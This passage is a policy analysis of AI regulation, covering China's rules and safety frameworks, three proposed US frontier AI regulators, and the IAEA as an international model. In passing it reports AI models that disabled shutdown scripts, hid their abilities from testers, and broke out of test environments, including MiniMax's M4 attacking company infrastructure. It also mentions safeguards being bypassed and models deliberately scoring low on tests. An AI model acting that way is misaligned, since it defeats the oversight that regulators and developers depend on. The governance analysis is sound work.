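China has been much slower with comprehensive legislation. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023. By November 2026 China still had no national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), though the state planning agency promised to speed up the work. The agency had made a similar promise in July, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. China has not been faster than the EU on comprehensive legislation, since the EU adopted the whole AI Act within 38 months of the Commission's proposal.

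The legislature has the capacity to pass laws, so its delay on AI seems to be deliberate. On 6 November its standing committee adopted laws on Antarctica and water and ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a briefing by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covers two state media articles from April 2026. They argued that "conditions are not ripe" for a single AI law, because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. Western critics of early regulation make the same argument.

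Chinese legislators have added AI to existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the revision to that law created no new binding duties for developers. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) became more cautious about binding rules after 2023 and has kept its influence by issuing guidance each year.

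Three groups of legal scholars have published draft AI laws. Two of the drafts are about 30 pages long, and the third, from Nanjing University, is 13. The Nanjing draft would set out principles and leave the details to agency rules. This would give the rules a firmer legal basis without requiring the legislature to approve every update. It would also leave most of the discretion with the agencies, which hold it now.

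### Content first, catastrophe later

Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, describe the generative AI rule as mainly concerned with content safety. TC260's requirements list five groups of risks: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. None of the five is about weapons or loss of control.

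The registration trigger has the same bias because it selects services by their influence on the public. A chatbot for teenagers has to register, but a model that is excellent at designing pathogens may not have to if the developer offers it only to a few laboratories. A test written for news feeds now determines which AI models officials examine, so China has its own version of the regulatory debt that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe in the United States.

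China's guidance has gone further than its binding rules. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's direction in September 2024 and has revised it each September since. The first edition said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

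The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways people might not foresee. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real systems. Companies disclosed similar breakouts in America only that summer, so the yearly revision covered a new danger within months.

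However, the frameworks are only advisory, and some of their recommendations are limited. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second edition warned of criminals training malicious models from open ones, but proposed little more than better assessment of inherited security flaws. Officials and their advisers also disagree about priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that, before the 2026 incidents, a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

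Two 2026 measures come closer to addressing the risks of frontier models. In April the industry ministry and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The review requirement applies during research, where the AI Act may not. However, a company's own committee may hesitate to stop the company's main project. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers of AI agents should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

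Officials may also lack the skill to judge the most capable models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that authority is split among many Chinese agencies and that those with the power to act lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. Checking 1,000 chatbot answers for political content takes far less expertise than testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

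### Open weights

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and as of early December 2026 no final rule specifically prevented this. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop such releases if it wanted to, so officials must have judged the risk of recent models acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill abroad. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents running their own models, because dissidents would still need closely monitored platforms to reach many people in China.

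Webster also suggests that officials may expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, since the leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind. That would give officials only about six months to react, and of the five rules in the table, only the one on generative AI clearly took less time than that. An informal order would be quicker, but it would have to reach the company before it published the model's weights.

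The government has started to consider restricting foreign access to Chinese AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options reportedly included barring public release. On 16 October the government published a draft export catalogue with 23 new entries on AI. It would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would also cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a developer's servers.

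CNAS saw the draft as a possible turn away from open weights, whereas Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a headline calling it "not the end of open weight". The effect on open weights largely depends on whether officials would treat publishing them online as an export. The catalogue is poorly suited to preventing catastrophic misuse because it is designed to keep valuable technology and secrets in China, so even a very dangerous model could pass if it contained no restricted technology.

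Some companies have acted before the government. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax found its M4 model could break out of a test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek has adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Both companies set these policies themselves and can change them.

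### What the speed costs

Chinese agencies are fast partly because they meet little formal resistance. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can challenge a penalty in court, but it cannot ask the court to strike down the agency's rule. Courts also settle disputes between companies and the people they harm. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. The opinion gives injured users some protection against companies, but it does not protect users or companies against the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

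Public consultation is short and agencies need not answer comments, but it still has some effect. The first draft of the generative AI rules required all training data to comply with state information controls, which would have set Chinese developers back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. The final version was milder. Concordia AI found that the final rule on AI companions dropped a requirement for a human to take over high-risk conversations, but strengthened protections for children and banned virtual partners for minors. Companies seem able to win changes when a rule would be costly, but people who object to the censorship have no comparable influence.

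Vague rules are quick to write and easy to extend to new products, but companies can't be sure in advance what officials will accept. The power to stop an unsafe chatbot also lets officials stop one that discusses politics. The US Commerce Department used similar discretion when it acted against Anthropic without published criteria or a clear route of appeal. As in China, leaving out these safeguards let officials act faster.

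### What a democracy could copy

Countries with strong courts could also use much of the Chinese method. A legislature could authorise an agency to regulate one product or danger at a time and to reuse a single register for each new rule. It could require developers to file test results before release, as Chinese chatbot companies do. It could also require the agency to publish its criteria and meet a deadline, and give developers a right of appeal. A yearly review like TC260's would also be easy to adopt, and the legislature could require the agency to turn urgent findings into rules.

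Interim rules are the most promising part of China's approach, but they need an expiry date. The 2023 "interim" measures on generative AI have none and are still in force. American drug law has a better model. When a new drug poses an imminent hazard, the attorney general can ban it for two years without the usual full review, and extend the ban by one year. The government then has to complete the ordinary procedure or let the ban lapse. Drug regulators face a pacing problem much like that of AI, because makers of designer drugs can alter a molecule faster than officials can study it.

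For frontier AI, legislators could base a rule's expiry date on the rate of progress. If they can tolerate eightfold growth in METR's time horizon before officials reconsider the rule, it should last three doublings, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days. One renewal would extend it to 26 months. California took just under 23 months to pass a permanent law, so 26 months would have been enough there, but the EU would have needed longer to finish its model rules.

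Developers might wait for an interim rule to lapse, and governments often renew temporary powers until they become permanent. Allowing only one renewal, and only with a vote of the legislature, would limit repeated renewals but give developers more reason to wait. The arrangement is therefore better suited to dangers that could do irreversible harm within those 26 months, such as help with biological weapons, than to chatbots' political opinions or effect on jobs. Courts would also need the power to suspend an interim rule quickly, since a company that won its case after two years would have obeyed an unlawful rule for the whole time it was in force.

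## Three designs for a United States frontier AI regulator

Interim rules need an agency to issue them, and the United States has none for frontier AI. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind each proposed a regulator. One would be a federal agency that could block a model's release, and the other would be a standards body funded mostly by the AI industry. An older academic proposal, regulatory markets, would require AI companies to buy supervision from competing private regulators. All three resemble arrangements in aviation or finance, where regulators have made serious mistakes that an AI regulator could repeat.

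### A federal agency that can block a release

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos have changed that, and that biological risks may soon follow. He now wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

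Anthropic (2026) published the details in a legislative framework in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, also the EU's threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Developers would test their own models and publish a risk report every six months. Each would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and publish a review of the report.

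The framework leaves open who would pay the evaluators. It suggests government money or a pooled industry fund, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. The hope is that a government agency will eventually be able to do the work itself. The framework would let developers and evaluators choose the tests, with guidance from the agency, so adding a test wouldn't require a new statute.

If a developer broke the rules, the agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic lists ways to prevent political abuse of these powers, such as making the agency sue for every remedy, with temporary orders available in an emergency. The agency might also be allowed to act on only four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, and a finding by the company or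 the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Under that second restriction, the agency could not block a model on the strength of government scientists' own tests if the evaluator disagreed with them and the company had not reported such a risk, whereas the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft on its own judgement.

A bigger difference from the FAA is that the framework sets no waiting period. A company publishes its test results when it releases a model, and the evaluator reviews a report that comes out twice a year, so a dangerous model could be on sale before any outsider has assessed it. To get what Amodei describes in his essay, Congress would have to require testing by an outside body before the public can use a model.

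### The 737 MAX and slow drug approval

The FAA is an attractive model because flying is so safe. American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the FAA relies heavily on manufacturers to check their own work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees carried out certification tasks on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. While designing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed a new flight-control system called MCAS so that it could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change or did not grasp its importance. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

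The FAA had the legal power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had done so. It lacked independent knowledge of the design and, arguably, the will to stop the country's largest aircraft maker from selling its main product. Evaluators with no financial ties to a developer would help an AI agency understand the models it regulates, but the agency could still hesitate to halt a model that thousands of businesses were waiting for.

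Drug regulators have had the opposite problem. Congress made drug approval much stricter in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the average number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 41 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. His critics reply that the decline had already begun and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. There is more precise evidence on the effects of speed from after 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to hire more reviewers and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, at least two and a half times as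 many as were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe, which they put at 56,000 at most.

An AI agency could easily become too slow, since the public blames officials for a disaster they allowed and rarely for a benefit they delayed. But the drug figures don't carry over directly, because an engineered virus would go on spreading, whereas no new patients take a bad drug once a company withdraws it. Suppose that delaying a model for a month costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Delaying a model that is good at designing pathogens could conceivably lower the risk that much, but this is hard to believe of a slightly better coding assistant, which is a reason to keep the agency's remit narrow. Amodei similarly wants stricter rules for AI models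 but faster approval of the drugs that AI helps to discover, which he says typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, dismissed any such agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints." China already makes companies register public chatbots before launch, though it mainly checks their content. The length of the waits would depend on how busy the testers are. In the simplest model of a queue, where one team tests one model at a time and models arrive at random, the average time from submission to result is the average testing time divided by the share of time the team is free. If a test takes ten days on average, developers wait an average of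 20 days for a result when the team is busy half the time, 30 days when it is busy two-thirds of the time, and 100 days when it is busy 90% of the time. An agency that promised results in 30 days on average would therefore have to leave its testers idle a third of the time, and legislators looking for budget cuts are likely to target that idle time first.

### An industry-funded standards body

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that the industry funds it and it sets and enforces the industry's rules under government supervision, in its case by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would provide most of the new body's money,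 because the body would need expensive experts and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The standards body would decide which models to cover by their scores on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Developers of these "Frontier-class" models would at first share them voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months and dropping those that have become too easy. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would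 later write its own secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. In a serious situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Defining frontier models by benchmark scores would cover small, efficient models that score highly but fall below a compute threshold. However, a developer can't be sure before training whether the rules will apply, and it might avoid them by making its model do badly on the tests. If the regulator keeps raising the required scores as the frontier advances, a model that was dangerous enough to review in 2027 will also escape review in 2029, though it can still help somebody make the same weapon. Keeping the required scores fixed for biological and cyber abilities, and raising them only for general ability, would prevent this.

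FINRA itself could not promise to change its rules every three months, because the SEC generally has to approve each change and has by statute 45 days for a simple case and up to 240 days for a difficult one. METR's time horizon would grow about 3.6-fold in 240 days at the 131-day doubling rate. Congress could avoid the delay by having the federal supervisor approve the standards body's methods once and letting the body replace individual tests without further approval.

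FINRA's record gives some support to both sides. Its predecessor, the NASD, ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers on it. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to act against dealers who were keeping their profit margins artificially wide, and made it spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC's supervision of the NASD worked in that case, though only after academics had published evidence of the problem. Supervision failed in the case of Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's own examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997.

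An AI standards body would also be more vulnerable than FINRA to members withholding money. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and firms that deal with the public must by law belong to it, so very few could hurt it this way. If six laboratories funded an AI body equally, each would provide a sixth of its budget, and any of them could leave during the voluntary phase. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. A private AI body would probably also need a federal agency's review before it could keep a model off the market. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, on the ground that the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body exercise such power alone.

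### The White House version

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials hoped to satisfy banks worried about cyberattacks as well as AI companies annoyed by the improvised interventions of June. They had not settled what the tests would cover, who would pay or what exactly the SEC would do. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan. Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" while a Chinese company, Moonshot, caught up.

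The administration then took a different course, and by early December 2026 it had not set up a FINRA-style body. *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that in August the administration was still working on a possibly voluntary checkpoint for the most powerful models, and suggested that banks could treat a pass as a seal of inspection. Such a checkpoint is closer to the voluntary review in the June executive order than to a new regulator. The White House accord in September relies on auditors the companies hire themselves.

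Some opponents of a new federal agency still want independent oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Concern about White House control is reasonable after the Commerce Department's sudden action against Anthropic in June. But reporting to the SEC would give only limited protection, because a February 2025 executive order requires independent agencies, including the SEC, to submit significant regulations to the White House for review.

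### Competing private regulators

Regulatory markets are meant to draw on the private sector's technical skill without letting industry set the goals. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed them for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023; final journal version 2026), argues that existing approaches have a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies cannot turn general goals into technical requirements quickly enough. The democratic deficit arises when they leave the details to industry standards bodies, because people whom voters cannot remove then decide how much risk or unfairness the public should accept. For example, the main ISO/IEC standard for managing AI tells a business to adopt objectives such as fairness but lets the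 business decide what they mean. The public also has to pay to read the standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen of them.

Under their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents. To get a licence, private regulators, which may be companies or charities, must show that their methods achieve those outcomes. Every AI company covered by the law must hire a licensed regulator, which writes detailed rules, monitors the company and can fine it. The company can switch to another licensed regulator, so regulators compete on cost and convenience, while the government audits them to make sure they don't compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to attract investment in new methods, such as software that samples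 a company's transactions automatically. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare companies from repeating the same tests.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the same idea for the largest AI companies. It proposes private bodies that would try different ways of holding developers to a high standard of care, and predicts that AI will let small teams of regulators do far more work. Supporters of similar schemes often call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state approve such bodies and would have given the developers they certified some protection in personal-injury lawsuits. It stalled in committee that year.

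Credit-rating agencies are a warning because they had government recognition and competed with one another, and the competition made their ratings worse. They are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks took packages of risky mortgages to whichever agency would rate them best. The official commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

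Anthropic calls the same danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team sometimes checked their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies in a similar way, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their own. Random assignment also stops companies from picking their regulator, and that choice is what creates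 the competition Hadfield and Clark want.

Measuring the outcome is harder still. A government can count fraudulent payments or car crashes and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many, but it can't do this for engineered pandemics. After n company-years without a disaster, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per company is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 company-years, or 30 years for ten companies. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to license regulators on the quality of their tests, so it would need much of the expertise that regulatory markets are supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every circumstance, and it looks much better suited to regulating hiring software or self-driving cars than to preventing the development of biological weapons.

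### One dangerous model under each design

| | Federal agency | Industry-funded body | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | those of large developers that train above 10^25 FLOP | those above benchmark scores that the body sets | whatever the law specifies |
| Who pays | undecided; perhaps government or a pooled industry fund | mostly industry | each company pays its private regulator |
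| Who gets access | an independent evaluator, perhaps later the agency | the body, federal agencies and national laboratories | the private regulator the company has hired |
| Who decides | the agency, perhaps only through a court | the company at first, later the body | the private regulator, under a government licence |
| How tests change | developers and evaluators revise them; the agency issues guidance | the body updates them about every three months | private regulators develop them; government checks results |

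Imagine a company with $2 billion in yearly AI revenue that has trained a model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Without safeguards, the model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. Its safeguards make it refuse, but testers get past them in one attempt out of 200. The company considers that rate acceptable and plans to launch in a month.

Anthropic's framework covers the company because of its size and computation. The evaluator examines the model and has to interpret the figure of one in 200. A determined person who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, or 1 − (199/200)^200, if the attempts are independent. If the evaluator therefore finds a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency can go to court, or issue a temporary order if the law allows one. If the evaluator is satisfied, the agency may have no grounds to act. The company could also launch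 the model before the evaluator has finished, because there is no waiting period.

Under Hassabis's plan, the model presumably scores high enough to count as Frontier-class. The standards body has up to 30 days to evaluate it, and a national laboratory can compare the model's advice with classified knowledge of what a real weapon would require, which few private evaluators could do. During the voluntary phase, the company can still launch against the body's advice or decline to submit the model. In the compulsory phase, a failed test keeps the model off the American market until the company fixes it. Hassabis does not suggest that the body could stop a launch abroad, and a virus made abroad with the model's help could still reach the United States.

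In a regulatory market, the company already has a private regulator, which may have been watching since training began and could have found the problem months earlier. The regulator orders better safeguards. The company might threaten to move to a rival regulator that counts one success in 200 attempts as a pass. If its regulator gave way, it could lose its licence, and therefore all its customers, but only if the government's auditors caught the mistake. To prevent such threats from working, the government could forbid a company to change regulators while an order was outstanding.

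Suppose a start-up with no revenue uses 10^24 FLOP to build a specialised biology model with the same dangerous ability. Anthropic's framework would not cover it, because the model used too little computation and the company is too small. Hassabis's probably would not cover it either, unless one of the benchmarks is specifically about biology. A regulatory market would cover it if legislators defined coverage by what a model can do, as Senator Warner's Secure AI Act does. If the start-up publishes the weights, a regulator could not recall them under any of the three designs.

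### Separating the people who write the tests

Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* was a response to the FINRA plans by three specialists, two of whom had held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute. They think a body like FINRA could work but that its designers have left five questions open:

- **Independence.** Industry funding creates the same conflict of interest as letting borrowers pay for their credit ratings. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but the public members can develop conflicts of their own.
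- **National security.** The tests would produce secrets, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. If it became too secretive, it would turn into an arm of the intelligence services without their usual controls. If it avoided sensitive topics, an adversary might discover a dangerous ability first.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body that industry funds as the judge of international standards. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
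- **Access and talent.** Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and most of the people who can test frontier models work for the companies.
- **Measurement.** There is no settled science of testing these models, and a certificate issued on one day says little about a system that keeps changing.

One proposal would divide the work among three organisations with separate budgets. The first would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. The second would build and maintain shared testing infrastructure, which the companies could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons. The third would carry out the evaluations. A company that paid for computers and software would therefore gain no influence over the pass mark. The Gujarat experiment similarly broke the financial link between auditor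 and factory.

Separation helps less with the other questions. Neutral funding for the specifications would probably have to come from Congress, which can cut it, or from charities, some of whose donors made their fortunes in AI. Three organisations would also have to agree before a new test could be used, so each would need a deadline for the tests to change every three months. Access is the easiest problem to solve by statute, because Congress can require it.

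### What OpenAI and Microsoft want

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the role of regulator to CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. Once it had enough staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would also check large developers periodically, including their progress towards AI that improves itself. These checks would cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

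OpenAI also wants developers to be free to release a model if CAISI misses a statutory deadline. American drug law had a similar rule until 1962, when a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Such a deadline protects developers from an understaffed agency, but it also lets a government that dislikes regulation easily disable the system by keeping the agency understaffed. Automatic release might be acceptable for most models if CAISI could obtain an extension for one that had already shown a dangerous ability.

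The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most of what OpenAI's system would need, including definitions of the thresholds and competent assessors, does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it. The same is true of the other designs. OpenAI also wants the federal law to pre-empt state laws on the same risks, whereas Anthropic would allow pre-emption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as those in its own framework. Supporters of regulation would be making a poor trade if they accepted pre-emption in exchange for an evaluator that can't block a release, although the states' own laws can't block one either.

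Microsoft, which also calls for compulsory government testing, wants the law to authorise stronger measures in advance. Officials would first demand more information, tests or safeguards, and could then restrict a company's access to computing power or put a capability under stronger public control. This would let them respond to a new danger without waiting for another law. But it would also give them broad discretion, so Microsoft's proposal would need safeguards against abuse at least as detailed as those in Anthropic's.

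Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has publicly gone further. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 letting the government halt the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous. He would also ban private companies from building AI applications to break encryption and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Smith also suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company like Microsoft.

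### Would the rules exclude rivals?

Smaller companies tend to suspect self-interest when large ones ask for regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it regulates. Endicott (2026) writes in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* that Microsoft's proposals look like an attempt to hold back smaller rivals.

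The economics behind the suspicion are sound. A $5 million evaluation would cost 0.025% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 1% for one that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The proposals mostly avoid this problem by leaving small companies out. Anthropic's framework exempts developers below its revenue and spending thresholds, Hassabis exempts models that are not at the frontier, and Microsoft would exempt open-weight models so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet. A start-up would pay the full cost only if it became a serious competitor, and by then it would probably have investors who could cover it.

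The large companies also disagree too much to look like a cartel. They differ over pre-emption and over whether an evaluator should be able to block a release, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes another split. But companies can capture a regulator by securing weak rules as easily as by securing rules that exclude competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills and finds that the strictest failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Under Hassabis's plan, laboratories would help write the first tests and could steer them towards dangers they already handle well. Funding the specifications from a neutral source would help prevent this.

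Foreign competitors have a better case than American start-ups. Hassabis's plan would apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights are public. Once the tests became compulsory, only models that had passed could be deployed in the United States. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rivals more expensive American models. A Chinese developer might refuse to hand an unreleased model to a body that works with American national laboratories, and American businesses would then lose a cheaper option even if the model was safe. The body could reduce the problem by testing open-weight models after publication, at its own expense, and letting businesses use any that pass. Microsoft's exemption would keep those models available without a test, but it would also let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous one.

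## An international agency on the model of the IAEA

A national regulator can keep a dangerous model off its own market, but it has no authority over a laboratory in another country. People who want international rules for AI therefore often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It does this on roughly €150 million a year, in countries that deeply distrust one another. But such an agency can do little without a treaty that obliges states to admit its inspectors.

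### Declarations, accounts and inspections

Nuclear inspections start from what a government declares. It tells the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, submits the designs of its nuclear plants and reports changes. Inspectors then check these accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each part of a plant, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

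Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then hold 550 kg, so if inspectors measure 547 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA designs its checks to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

Accounting alone is not enough at a large plant because small measurement errors add up. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also seals containers, installs cameras and sends inspectors at short notice.

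When inspectors find a breach, the case goes to the IAEA's board of 35 member states. The board can demand a correction, cut off the agency's technical help and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Sanctions can take years even without a veto. An exile group revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant in August 2002, and the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. With a doubling time of 131 days, METR's time horizon for AI models would double about 12 times in a period that long.

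The duty to accept inspections comes mostly from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament but choose which of their plants to open to inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed treaty on AI, notes that governments created the IAEA, the NPT and the later limits on American and Soviet arsenals through separate treaties. Founding an AI agency would likewise be a separate task from persuading states to admit its inspectors.

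### A new power after each failure

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, with no country able to veto punishments for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN what became the IAEA, a much more modest agency that would spread peaceful nuclear technology and keep some watch over its use.

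| Date | Step | Failure behind it | New power |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1957 | IAEA statute takes effect | secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union (1949) or Britain (1952) from testing bombs | inspection of projects that the agency helps or states volunteer |
| March 1970 | NPT takes effect | France (1960) and China (1964) had tested bombs, and no country had to open all its plants | inspection of all nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons |
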